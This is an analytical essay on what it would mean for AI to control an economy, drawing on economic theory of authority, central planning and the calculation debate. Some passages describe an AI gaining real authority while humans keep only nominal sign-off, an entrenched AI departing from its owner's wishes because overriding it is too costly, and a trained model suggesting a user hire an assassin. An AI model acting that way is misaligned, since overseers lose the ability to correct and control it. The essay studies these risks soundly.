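# What it would mean for an AI to control the economy

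## Economic control and how to tell who holds it

An economy is the set of institutions that govern how people produce, exchange and consume goods and services. *Capitalist institutions*, part of CORE Econ's online textbook, defines institutions as the laws and informal rules that regulate how people deal with one another. Controlling part of an economy means determining what happens there. No single person or body controls the whole of a modern market economy. Legislatures, central banks, company boards, plant managers, lenders and shoppers each determine some of what happens, and many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) to do so.

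Whether an AI could hold such control depends on which economic decisions that control covers. Parson (2020), in *Max*, imagined an AI planner with unlimited computing power and asked whether it could run an economy better than markets do. To answer, he first had to define "run". He gave the planner authority over production but not consumption, so people still choose what to buy. They also still work, and they still face prices because goods remain scarce. He would probably have reached a different answer if he had given the planner different authority.

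### Four things to control

A neighbourhood bakery illustrates the kinds of control that might count as control of the economy. A legislature sets rules from outside the shop, such as the minimum wage the bakery must pay. The owner controls the company and can open a second branch, replace the manager or sell up. Control of production is narrower and exercised more often. In most bakeries, the head baker decides each evening how many loaves to bake, from which flour and on whose shift. Allocation is about who gets what. The bread goes to whoever pays the posted price, and a bank allocates credit when it decides whether the bakery or the hairdresser next door gets a loan. An investor who supplies capital makes much the same choice, but takes a share of the business instead of a promise of repayment.

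One party can hold all of these powers. In a centrally planned economy such as the Soviet Union, the government made the rules, controlled production through its ownership of capital goods (machinery, buildings, equipment), and decided who received the output. Under capitalism, these powers are divided among many parties and limited by competition. CORE Econ gives the example of an owner who is the boss to her employees but just another seller to customers, who can go to the next shop. An AI that ran every bakery in a town would therefore have more power over customers than an AI that ran only one, even if the software were identical.

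### Formal and real authority

The party with the right to make a decision often does not make it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the board may defer to the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions send them.

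Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap to differences in what people know. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look alike at the start. Some of the projects would do serious damage, so picking one at random is worse than picking none. Both investigate, and the superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If the superior learns it, she picks her own favourite whatever he proposes. If she doesn't, she does best to accept his proposal, provided that the projects he prefers benefit her on average. The subordinate therefore in effect decides when he knows what the projects are worth and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

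Suppose e is 0.9. If E is 0.8, the subordinate decides with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If E falls to 0.1, he decides with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. (Nothing happens when neither of them knows enough, which is 2% of cases at first and 9% afterwards.) Formal rights are the same throughout, and the superior can still overrule any proposal.

How much the change hurts her depends on how far the two want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a parameter α, the fraction of the return from her own favourite project that the subordinate's favourite brings her on average. If her favourite is worth B, her expected return, not counting the effort of investigating, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If B is 100 and α is 0.95, the fall in E lowers her return from about 97 to 87. If α is 0.5, her return drops from 89 to about 50. The subordinate gains the same amount of real authority in both cases,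 so a large transfer of real authority is not in itself evidence of harm.

Several ordinary things lower E. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week she spends checking the proposal is a week of lost sales, and Aghion and Tirole show that she then checks less. She also has less reason to look closely at the work of someone who is usually right. When a person oversees proposals from a machine, this becomes a design problem, which Athey, Bryan and Gans treat in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* as a need to keep the human making an effort. But an AI that works for the superior could raise E and move decisions back towards the top.

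If the subordinate is an AI system, the argument needs little change. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to systems that support managers' decisions and locates the risk in the menu: a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes up the human side. It applies the old idea of a manager's span of control to AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a task over many steps through tools such as accounts and payments. The open problem is how many of them one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with few enough errors. (Economists also use "agent" for anyone who decides on behalf of someone else, the "principal". In that sense the subordinate in the model is an agent, whether person or machine.)

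Formal authority still has some use to a superior who knows little, if her subordinate can supply evidence she can verify. She can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the projects that would hurt her. For example, a bank manager who cannot judge an AI's lending proposals can demand proof that none of them breaches a limit on losses. The tactic fails when the AI can offer only a recommendation and nothing she can check.

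### Residual control rights

No contract covers every eventuality. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, then learns that a further run, which the contract doesn't cover, would be profitable. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. In the model, the two strike a new bargain and a worthwhile run goes ahead, but a printer who owns the press can threaten to refuse and so gets more of the gain.

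*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces the owner's right to one power, that of keeping other people away from the asset. Its example is a yacht with a skipper, a chef, and a tycoon who entertains on board. The chef could learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100 to himself, and the tycoon would value the result at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to divide the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split leaves him 80, which is less than learning the cuisine would cost him, so he doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon, since another skipper is easy to find. He gets 120, so he learns the cuisine. The chef then serves the interest of the person who could keep him off the yacht, even though nobody has ordered him to.

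Instructions to an AI have gaps, as contracts do. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote an example of a task people may come to give an agent: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. This instruction leaves almost everything open, including what to sell, whom to buy it from and how hard to bargain with suppliers. The user owns the account and the money, so she has the residual right to make these decisions and can cut the agent off. But unless she checks on its work, the agent makes nearly all of them in practice.

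The power to exclude can also be used against a company that rents an AI model. If the company has built its work around the model, it needs access to an asset that somebody else owns, so it is in roughly the same position as the chef.

### The steps of a decision

A decision has several steps, and different parties can be responsible for different steps. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) distinguishes four: proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring, defined as measuring how well people have performed and rewarding them accordingly. The same people usually propose and carry out a course of action, so Fama and Jensen group those steps as "decision management". They group approving and monitoring as "decision control".

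An AI may hold some steps and not others. In the bakery's case, the bank's AI reads the loan application and drafts an offer, a loan officer approves it, the AI releases the money, and a year later an audit team looks at how such loans have turned out. The AI has all of the decision management and none of the decision control. If the bank lets the AI approve loans below $50,000 without asking, the AI holds three of the four steps for those loans, and people keep only the monitoring. A rival bank might do the opposite, with staff who draft and pay out the loans and an AI that approves them, so it would be only partly true at either bank that the AI decides on loans.

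Approval is also a matter of degree. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates an AI's recommendation from how much authority that recommendation receives, and models an organisation that adjusts the authority as the quality of the AI's information changes. The modelled organisation relies mainly on outside validation, and much less on the AI's stated confidence.

Fama and Jensen split decisions up because they worried that managers who bear little of the gain or loss from their choices may choose badly for those who do bear it. They argue that organisations with such managers survive partly because they give decision control to someone else. Where one or two people hold both management and control, as in a family bakery, those people usually also have the claim on whatever money is left after everyone else has received their fixed payments, so the risk to their own wealth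 restrains them. An AI that held all four steps would combine management and control without that restraint, because it would have no wealth of its own at risk. Fama and Jensen were writing about people, and an AI with the right goals might not need the restraint.

Humans may not always make the final decision. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which several agents handle a decision in turn, and each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. In the best order, the last agent is the one with the highest ratio of the chance of correcting an error to the chance of introducing one. As a hypothetical example, a human who corrects 60% of errors and introduces errors into 5% of sound decisions has a ratio of 12. If an AI corrects 70% and introduces errors into 2%, its ratio is 35, so by this criterion it should review the human's decisions. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh expected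 humans to remain the final decision-makers for the time being but did not consider this inevitable.

### A test of control

Taken together, these ideas give four questions to put to any claim that some party, human or machine, controls a piece of the economy.

1. Whose choice changes the outcome?
2. Who can override that choice, and at what cost?
3. Who sets the objective?
4. Who keeps the proceeds?

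A choice changes the outcome only if something different would have happened without it. If the bakery's pricing software doubles the price of a loaf and customers go next door, the software controls the bakery's price but very little else. Control is harder to judge inside an organisation. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at who benefits from decisions, whom people try to win over, and how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warn that counting overruled proposals is misleading, because subordinates don't send proposals they expect to be refused. A manager may likewise approve 99% of an AI's proposals because she no longer reads them, or because the AI has learned her tastes so well that it proposes only what she would have chosen. She has lost real authority in the first case but kept much of it in the second. To distinguish the two cases, one could slip in proposals she would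 certainly reject if she read them, and count how many she approves.

Overriding means stopping or reversing a decision made by another person or a machine. Its cost matters as much as the right to do it. Aghion and Tirole discuss what they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in afterwards, at a cost. Suppose reversing a project costs the superior 50. She will then tolerate a project that loses her 30 but reverse one that loses her 80. The subordinate can therefore impose any loss below 50, even though the superior has the formal right to reverse it. Aghion and Tirole's examples of costly intervention include impeaching a president and taking over a company to remove its management. For an AI system, the cost might be running a warehouse by hand while engineers install a replacement. Speed matters too, since an override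 that takes a week cannot stop a payment that clears in a second.

A superior who rarely intervenes may still be in control. She may have built a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, because subordinates show more initiative when they expect to be left alone. She could start intervening more often whenever she chose, unlike someone who accepts every proposal because she cannot judge any of them.

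The person who writes down an AI's objective may not have set the objective it pursues. Hadfield and Koh compare the designer's problem to drafting a contract. No specification of what to reward can be complete, so even when a system is plainly optimising, its designers cannot be sure what it is optimising. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, though nobody had set that objective. Identifying who set an AI's objective therefore requires knowing both who specified the goal and whether the system's behaviour follows it.

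Proceeds are a poor guide to who decides. Hart and Moore separate the right to control an asset from the right to the profit it earns, and point out that a firm can contract for a share of another firm's profit without gaining any say in how that firm is run. Proceeds do help show whom the decisions are meant to benefit. I put the most weight on choice and override, because a party that can neither change an outcome nor reverse it does not control it, even if it receives all the proceeds.

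### One AI, many copies, many rivals

"AI control of the economy" could describe a single system in charge, many copies of one model working in different companies, or many different AIs competing. Parson's planner, Max, is a single system with one objective. He also considers an economy in which each firm has its own AI manager. He counts these managers as separate AIs, rather than as Max itself, only if Max cannot see fully inside the firm and the manager's objective differs at least slightly from Max's.

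Copies of one model are harder to classify. Copies in rival companies may share no information and work for different owners, so nobody is deciding centrally. They are still likely to make the same mistakes, and Hadfield and Koh warn that such mistakes do not cancel out across the economy. Suppose five banks each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a loan to a sound bakery. If their errors are independent, all five refuse it one time in 100,000. If all five run the same model on the same data, all five refuse it one time in ten. No one has decided to deny the bakery credit, but whoever trains and updates the model could change the outcome, because one revision changes the decision at every bank.

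Competing AIs with different developers, owners and objectives could make every business decision in a country without any one of them controlling its economy, much as no single manager controls it today. People might still have lost a great deal of control. How much control humans have given up and how much any one AI has gained are separate quantities, and either can be large without the other being large.

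### Control by an AI and control through one

Suppose an investor owns 500 bakeries and has one AI run them all. She wrote its goal, she takes the profits, and she could switch to a competitor's product overnight. She controls the bakeries through the AI, even if she tells a dismissed baker that the algorithm made the decision. The AI lets her direct more than she could have managed alone. Among other changes, Parson expects such systems to give more power to people and organisations that already have some.

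The case is different if the AI has run the business for ten years, no employee knows the suppliers or the delivery routes, and replacing it would close the shops for months. The owner still wrote the goal and still takes the profits, but the AI can now depart from her wishes by a wide margin before it becomes worth removing. Within that margin the AI has control, whether or not it wanted control or has any legal right to it.

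Law could move the line further. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make AI agents accountable. One is to register each agent to an identified person or organisation that is responsible for everything it does. The other is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, which could sue, be sued and hold assets in its own name that a court could seize. Registration keeps a human owner identifiable, although she may be held responsible for acts she could neither foresee nor prevent. Under legal personhood the AI could keep the proceeds, and if nobody could easily override it or reset its objective, the answer to all four questions would be the AI.

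Most real arrangements will be less clear than either of these. *Intelligent AI Delegation* anticipates economies in which AI agents act for different people and organisations, or for other agents whose objectives are unknown. A purchase might then pass through several agents between the person who wanted something and the supplier. To find out who controls that purchase, one has to ask the same questions at each step.

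## Planning an economy by computation

An AI with authority over all production would still have to work out what each plant should make, and how. It would start from the available resources, the known methods of turning them into goods, and an objective function, which is the quantity the planner wants to maximize or minimize. From these it would calculate the quantities to produce. The same calculation gives every scarce resource a shadow price, the amount by which the objective would improve if the planner had one more unit of that resource.

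### Kantorovich's method

In 1937 the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to cut sheets of plywood into a specified assortment of pieces with as little waste as possible. According to Gardner (1990), Kantorovich felt burned out by pure mathematics and wanted more practical work as the threat from fascist Germany grew. He developed the method now called linear programming.

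In symbols, the planner chooses a list of outputs y to make v·y as large as possible, subject to Cy ≤ x. Here v lists the value placed on a unit of each good, C the amount of each resource that a unit of each good uses, and x the stock of each resource. "Linear" means that twice the output needs exactly twice the inputs and is worth twice as much. A resource that the best plan leaves partly unused has a shadow price of zero, since another unit would also go unused.

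The same mathematics can be applied beyond plywood. Kantorovich recalled in his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, that he was most attracted by extending the method to an industry, a region and the whole national economy. But the method does not supply the values in v. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi 2012) points out that Kantorovich avoided choosing them by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, such as three nappies for every towel, and maximising the number of such bundles. Somebody still has to make the political choice of proportions.

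### Two power plants

Suppose a grid must supply 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour. Plant A can produce up to 80 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B up to 60 MW at $50. The cheapest plan takes 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B and costs $2,600.

If demand rose by 1 MW, B would have to supply it, so the shadow price of power is $50. If the grid operator charges everyone that price, buyers pay $5,000. B only covers its running costs, while A earns $2,400 above its running costs. Another megawatt of capacity at A would replace one from B and save $30, so the shadow price of A's capacity is $30. This price also indicates whether expanding A is worthwhile, but only for the first 20 MW, after which A would have replaced B entirely. Extra capacity at B is worth nothing, because 40 MW of B's existing capacity is already idle.

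Now suppose B's owner falsely reports a cost of $90. The quantities don't change, because no other plant can supply the last 20 MW. The price rises to $90 and buyers pay $9,000. The computer has calculated the correct price for the costs it received. Of the extra $4,000, B gets $800 and A, whose owner told the truth, gets $3,200. A third plant with a cost of $60 would limit the price increase, since B would lose its sales if its owner reported a cost above $60. Shalizi considers lies a more serious problem than random errors. A planner can allow for random errors statistically and still do well on average, but Shalizi knows of no good mathematical way to deal with lies.

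Grid operators solve much larger versions of this problem. In much of the United States, plant owners send offers to an operator such as PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states. The operator's software chooses which plants to run the next day, and about every five minutes it recalculates how much each should produce. The price at each point on the network is the shadow price of delivering one more megawatt there. For example, suppose all the buyers and plant B are in a town, and the line from plant A can carry only 70 MW. A then supplies 70 MW and B supplies 30 MW. Power costs $50 in the town and $20 at A's end of the line. Another megawatt of line capacity is worth the $30 difference, but more capacity at A would now be worth nothing because the line is full.

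Operators also watch for false reports. If a plant faces too little competition, they can replace its offer with an estimate of its costs. The software determines which plants run from minute to minute, but people decide what to offer, what to build and which rules the software follows. Control-room staff can also intervene.

Electricity is unusually well suited to planning by computation. A megawatt-hour is equally useful whichever plant produces it, meters record who supplied it, and engineers know the physics of the network. Demand over the next hour is fairly predictable. Supply must match demand at every moment, which leaves no time for buyers and sellers to negotiate, and almost everyone accepts low cost and reliable supply as the goal. Winter coats have few of these properties. They vary in size, cloth and cut, and no meter can measure how well a coat suits its wearer.

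### What governments tried

Soviet planners mostly worked by hand. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) describes a system of yearly output targets and balance sheets. For each major product, planners listed the expected supply on one side and the expected uses on the other. They then adjusted the figures until the two sides matched, but each adjustment upset other balances.

Suppose builders need 100 tonnes of steel, each tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel to mine. The first 100 tonnes of steel require 100 tonnes of coal, which require another 10 tonnes of steel, which require another 10 tonnes of coal, and so on. The totals come to about 111 tonnes of each. A planner who orders only the first 100 tonnes of each leaves the builders about 10 tonnes of steel short.

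With thousands of products and a yearly deadline, Soviet planners had time for only a few rounds. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) summarises what critics such as the economist Alec Nove found: instructions lumped many products together, supplies of particular items did not match demand, and managers filled the gaps by informal barter. A factory could therefore meet its plan without making what its customers needed. The first Soviet input-output model, a table of how much of each product goes into making the others, appeared in 1960 and distinguished 157 products. Nove later put the number of identifiably different products in the Soviet economy at 12 million, so each line in a table of that size would stand for about 76,000 of them. The data were also poor. Said cites a researcher who complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% modelling.

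Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted to replace the paperwork with a computer network. His 1960s proposal, later known as OGAS, would have linked a centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and some 20,000 terminals. In 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to fund the full scheme, and ministries went on building separate systems that mostly could not exchange data. No one tested whether the network could have computed a good plan. Shalizi quotes a passage from *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners, in which a critic calculates that the best computer of the day would need about a hundred million years to run Glushkov's scheme.

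In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn, which used telex machines to connect state-run factories to a computer in Santiago. The factories sent in figures such as output, supplies and worker absences. Software compared these with the expected range and flagged anything unusual. If a factory did not fix the problem in the time allowed, the warning went to the officials above it. In October 1972 a strike by truck owners cut off deliveries across the country. Officials used the telex network to find out which places were short of goods and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running.

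*Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, treats Cybersyn as a failed attempt at planning by computer and points to the shortages and black markets of those years. This is weak evidence against planning by optimisation, because Cybersyn monitored factories and passed on messages but did not compute a national plan or set prices. The military coup of 1973 also ended it before Beer's team had finished.

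### How hard is the computation?

Cottrell and Cockshott argue that computers had made planning feasible by 1993. They extend the steel and coal example to 10 million products, calculating how much of each the economy must produce to supply people with a given set of final goods. They estimate how long this would take on a mid-1980s supercomputer that could carry out 200 million instructions a second.

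The answer depends almost entirely on the method. Gaussian elimination, the standard textbook procedure, solves the equations exactly, but the number of calculations grows with the cube of the number of products. A planner can instead guess the totals, see how far off they are, and correct them, much as in the rounds of steel and coal. Cottrell and Cockshott allow 20 rounds. Finally, they use the fact that most products do not go directly into most others. If each product has about 100 direct inputs, most entries in the table are zero, and the computer can skip them.

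The right-hand column gives computing times based on their instruction counts for a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second, roughly the speed of today's largest supercomputers. These times exclude the time needed to move data.

| Method | Steps for 10 million products | Mid-1980s supercomputer | Recent supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 10²¹ | 1.5 million years | about 3 hours |
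| Repeated correction | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 years | 0.02 seconds |
| Repeated correction, skipping zeros | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes | under a millionth of a second |

Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, objects that this calculation solves the wrong problem, though he does not dispute that computers can do it quickly. He was answering an earlier paper by Cockshott, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, but the objection applies here too. The calculation adds up the resources a plan needs after somebody has decided how much of each final good to make and chosen one way of making it. In the steel example, someone has already settled on 100 tonnes and on a process that uses coal.

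The planner also cannot simply choose the most efficient process. If one process uses less coal and another uses less labour, the more efficient one depends on how much coal and labour are worth, which the planner learns only by solving the larger problem. Cottrell and Cockshott propose, as a shortcut, valuing everything by the labour time needed to make it and letting consumer demand guide what to produce. But labour time alone would not show that another megawatt of capacity at plant A is worth $30, because that value comes from the scarcity of A's capacity, however many hours went into building it.

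For the larger problem, the best guarantee Shalizi found is that the work grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to choose, so a problem a thousand times bigger takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012 a good commercial program could handle 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously reduced that to one second. The plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand locations, Nove's 12 million products become 12 billion variables, and a single plan takes about a thousand years.

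Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the time needed depends mostly on the number of variables, not the precision of the answer. Computing only the prices and letting firms choose the quantities doesn't help either, since every known way of finding the best prices is about as hard as finding the best plan. The n^3.5 figure is an upper bound for all linear programs of a given size, and a problem that splits into nearly independent parts can be far easier to solve. Shalizi doubts that an economy splits up this way, because every industry draws on the same limited supply of labour.

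All this assumes that production is linear, and much of it isn't. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether it carries one passenger or a hundred. Fixed costs like these make the planning problem non-convex, which means that a plan with the flight and a plan without it may both be possible even though a plan halfway between them, with half a flight, is not. No general method solves large problems of this kind efficiently.

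They also undermine the prices. Suppose plant B must produce at least 40 MW whenever it runs. To meet demand of 100 MW, the grid takes 40 from B and 60 from A. A has spare capacity, so another megawatt would cost only $20. At that price, B loses $1,200 in the hour, and its owner would rather shut it down even though the grid needs it. Grid operators routinely face this problem and pay such plants extra. They manage because they have a limited number of plants to schedule and can accept a plan very close to the best.

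### What faster machines change

Better algorithms and faster computers have both sped up planning calculations since the 1980s. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. A machine 50,000 times as fast as the one Shalizi imagined would cut his thousand years to about a week. The largest supercomputers have roughly that much raw speed, but they get it from many processors working at once, and he doubted that economic problems divide up well enough to use them fully. Some newer algorithms divide the work better, but they approach the exact answer more slowly. Even so, if the plan also had to distinguish a thousand delivery dates, the faster machine would need about 600 million years by the same formula.

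Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, reach a similarly discouraging result for a different task, dividing every good among all the world's people and businesses to make them as satisfied as possible. They estimate that one of the fastest supercomputers would take 108,529 years to do this for 373 million goods (the number of products on Amazon) and 8.2 billion recipients. With only about 59,000 goods, it could finish in a day.

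The larger figure rests on the doubtful assumption that the value of any good to a person may depend on how much she has of every other good. The value of a baseball may depend on whether she has a bat, but it hardly depends on how many roof tiles she has. If the value of each good depended on only 100 others, the same arithmetic would give about 11 days. The computer does not have to solve this problem if people choose their own purchases.

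Today's computers can therefore easily add up what a given plan requires and optimise an industry or a coarse plan for a country, but they cannot reliably find the best plan for every product, place and date. Shalizi describes the difficulties as ones of scale rather than principle, so this limit will move as computers improve. Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, argues that the limit hardly matters, because the information a planner needs cannot be collected in one place. Long before such computers existed, Mises, Hayek and Lange argued over whether a planner could collect that information.

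### Three jobs for an unlimited computer

For Parson's planner, Max, computing power is no obstacle, so the remaining question is what Max should decide. Parson compares three designs.

"Quantity Max" works like a Soviet planner who never makes arithmetic mistakes. It gives each firm a delivery of inputs and a quota of goods to produce, and these balance across the economy. Parson rejects this design because a manager who has information that Max lacks can meet the quota and still cut quality, skim off supplies, mistreat workers or dump waste. Max could give more detailed orders, but then there would be little reason to have a manager. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager keeps real authority over whatever Max cannot observe, however much computing power Max has.

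"Price Max" sets the price of everything, including wages and the goods that firms buy from one another. Firms decide what to make and how, and they keep enough of the profit to give managers a reason not to waste steel. But Max has to stop people from trading at other prices on the black market, and he needs accurate information about every firm's costs and every buyer's preferences to get the prices right. If he succeeds, many of his prices will be the ones a competitive market would have set anyway.

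So Parson's third design starts from those prices. He calls it "Pigovian Max", after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing people for the harm they do to others. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now. Max then adds a tax equal to the harm their trade does to everyone else, or a subsidy equal to the benefit, and both sides see the amount before they commit.

The two power plants show how this works. Suppose each megawatt-hour from A causes $40 of harm from pollution, and each one from B causes $5. With taxes equal to that harm, A costs $60 per megawatt-hour and B costs $55, so the grid now takes 60 MW from B and 40 MW from A. Running costs rise from $2,600 to $3,800, but the harm falls from $3,300 to $1,900, so society is $200 better off. Max needs an estimate of the harm, but if both owners report honestly, he doesn't need to investigate what either plant costs to run.

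Parson prefers this design because it uses what buyers and sellers already know, leaves them free to trade as they like, and corrects for harms that market prices don't reflect. It may also be a smaller change than it sounds. Many governments already tax fuel and tobacco, and if a small number of goods cause most of the harm, Max could leave most other prices alone.

The advantage shrinks when sellers have market power. If B's owner again claims a cost of $90, a pollution tax doesn't correct it. Parson would have Max examine firms' accounts and adjust prices to remove the excess profit. He accepts that Max might sometimes have to work out what a price should have been. In those cases Pigovian Max needs much the same information as Price Max. People might also bargain differently, or try to manipulate the initial price, because they know Max will adjust it.

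Parson's argument depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is about data, which he calls the weakest link in the thought experiment. If Max had complete and accurate information about every firm and consumer, Price Max could both match the market's prices and correct them, and the third design would lose much of its advantage. Parson thinks that sensors and business records may already supply most of what Max needs to know about production. He is less sure about knowledge that people cannot put into words. He assumes this problem is manageable, but says the assumption is open to dispute.

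Parson also assumes that firms continue to exist, with managers who have interests of their own, and his case against Quantity Max depends on this. If AI systems ran the firms and Max could see everything they did, managers could no longer hide waste or cut quality unnoticed, and direct orders would work better. Parson argues that removing human managers would reduce the problem without eliminating it, since workers would still know things that Max did not. But his objection gets weaker as AI takes over more management, at least where the AI managers can be inspected.

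Free consumption matters because people's purchases show Max what they want. An AI that assigned everyone their food and clothes would have to ask people what they want or guess. Parson admits that purchases are an imperfect guide, since people buy things that harm them and later regret it. He still keeps consumer choice, partly because he thinks telling people what to consume would take away too much of their liberty.

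Pigovian Max's control would depend on how finely he sets the taxes. One rate for each type of good would resemble an ordinary sales tax. A separate rate for each transaction would let him charge poorer buyers less, or tax firms that make their workers miserable. It would also let whoever sets his objective penalise people for their religion or their looks. Without giving orders, Max could make a product, or a person's labour, too expensive for anyone to buy. Parson concludes that this version of Max looks more like a regulator involved in every sale than a replacement for the market.

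## What a planner must know, and where decisions are best made

Economists have argued since 1920, in what they call the socialist calculation debate, over whether any planner could get the data that Parson assumed Max would have. They had governments in mind, but most of what they wrote applies equally to an AI because it concerns what any single decision-maker could know about an economy.

### Machines that nobody sells

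In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) allows his imaginary socialist state to have trade and even money. Citizens receive coupons for food, clothes and cinema seats, and they may swap what they get. If smokers regularly trade one cigar for five cigarettes, the state learns how people value the two. But the community owns every oven, mill and lathe and never sells any of them, so these production goods never have a price.

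Suppose the planner can bake the same bread in ovens that take a lot of steel and little gas, or little steel and a lot of gas. A private baker adds up the cost of each method and picks the cheaper. The planner knows what people will give up for a loaf, but for the ovens has only two lists of physical quantities, which don't show which method sacrifices more. Mises concluded that a state which owned all the means of production could not calculate rationally. Megger points out that Mises meant this to hold even if everyone worked selflessly for the common good.

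Kantorovich's method undermines one step of the argument. It gives steel and gas shadow prices without anybody selling either, just as it valued another megawatt of capacity at plant A at $30. Megger, who also thinks central planning must fail, accepts that Mises put too much weight on the lack of a common unit of account. Given only physical quantities and production techniques, an algorithm can work out which combinations of goods can be produced. But calculating the $30 required each plant's costs and capacity, as well as the demand for power. A calculation for the whole economy would require the costs and capacity of every producer and the demand for every good.

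### Prices by trial and error

Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that a planner could find the right prices without knowing all those facts. Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. People buy consumer goods freely, the state owns the firms, and a Central Planning Board sets the price of every input. Each manager must produce as cheaply as possible and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The Board raises a good's price when there is a shortage and lowers it when there is a surplus.

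Suppose the Board prices steel at $100 a tonne. Factories order 120 tonnes and the mills offer 90, so the Board raises the price to $110. Orders fall to 108 tonnes and the mills offer 99. At $115, factories order 102 tonnes and the mills offer slightly more, so the price that balances orders and supply is just below $115. The Board can find this price by comparing the two totals, without knowing how any mill makes steel or why any factory wants it.

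Many economists thought this settled the matter. Robert Heilbroner, who was a student in the 1930s, remembered the feeling that Lange had won decisively, but by 1990 he had decided that "Mises was right", as Boettke, Candela and Truitt recount in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024).

The scheme depends heavily on its managers. In Kochanowicz's summary, Friedrich Hayek asked in 1940 what would motivate a manager to look for a cheaper method, or stop him from cheating. To check on him, the Board would have to compare his costs with those of methods he did not use, which would take many inspectors who knew his trade as well as he did. Trial and error also works only on goods that already exist, because a warehouse cannot run short of a product that nobody has made.

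Lange later lost interest in trial and error. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he proposed putting the equations on a computer and compared the market to "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The computer would be faster, but it would need far more information. A Board that counts tonnes can do without the equations, but to use the computer it would need somebody to supply every number in them.

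### The person on the spot

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that if someone had all the relevant information, a settled list of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, finding the best use of those means would be a matter of pure logic. He denied that anyone could ever be in that position, because the knowledge exists only in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people.

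Much of what a planner must know is not the sort of knowledge that experts have. Hayek's examples of people who have it include a shipper who makes a living by filling space on half-empty tramp steamers, an estate agent who deals in temporary opportunities, and anyone who knows of an idle machine. Such facts soon go out of date. In his view, economic problems arise only because things change, and even a large, mechanised factory keeps running because people make small adjustments every day. If nothing unexpected happened, it would be much easier to draw up a plan covering several years.

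So the person on the spot should decide. A baker knows her own street but not what is happening to the wheat harvest, and she doesn't need to know about the harvest if she knows the price of flour. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because somebody has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone. The price rises, users of tin use less of it or switch to substitutes, and the substitutes become scarcer too. Hardly any of these people know what started it. Hayek added that even a single mind in charge of everything would have to attach numbers like prices to resources, because it could not rework the whole plan after every small change. Kantorovich's shadow prices are such numbers, but Hayek disputed that one mind could know enough to calculate them.

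Part of Hayek's case is out of date. He wrote that knowledge of time and place cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality. A planner in 1945 might have seen only one figure for flour, but a database today can record the mill, grade and location of every sack. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, took Hayek's remark to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with dispersed information. That doesn't follow, because a model need not work from totals. Hayek's argument is stronger for facts that nobody records, either because they matter for only an hour or because the person who knows them cannot put them into words.

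### Knowledge that comes from competing

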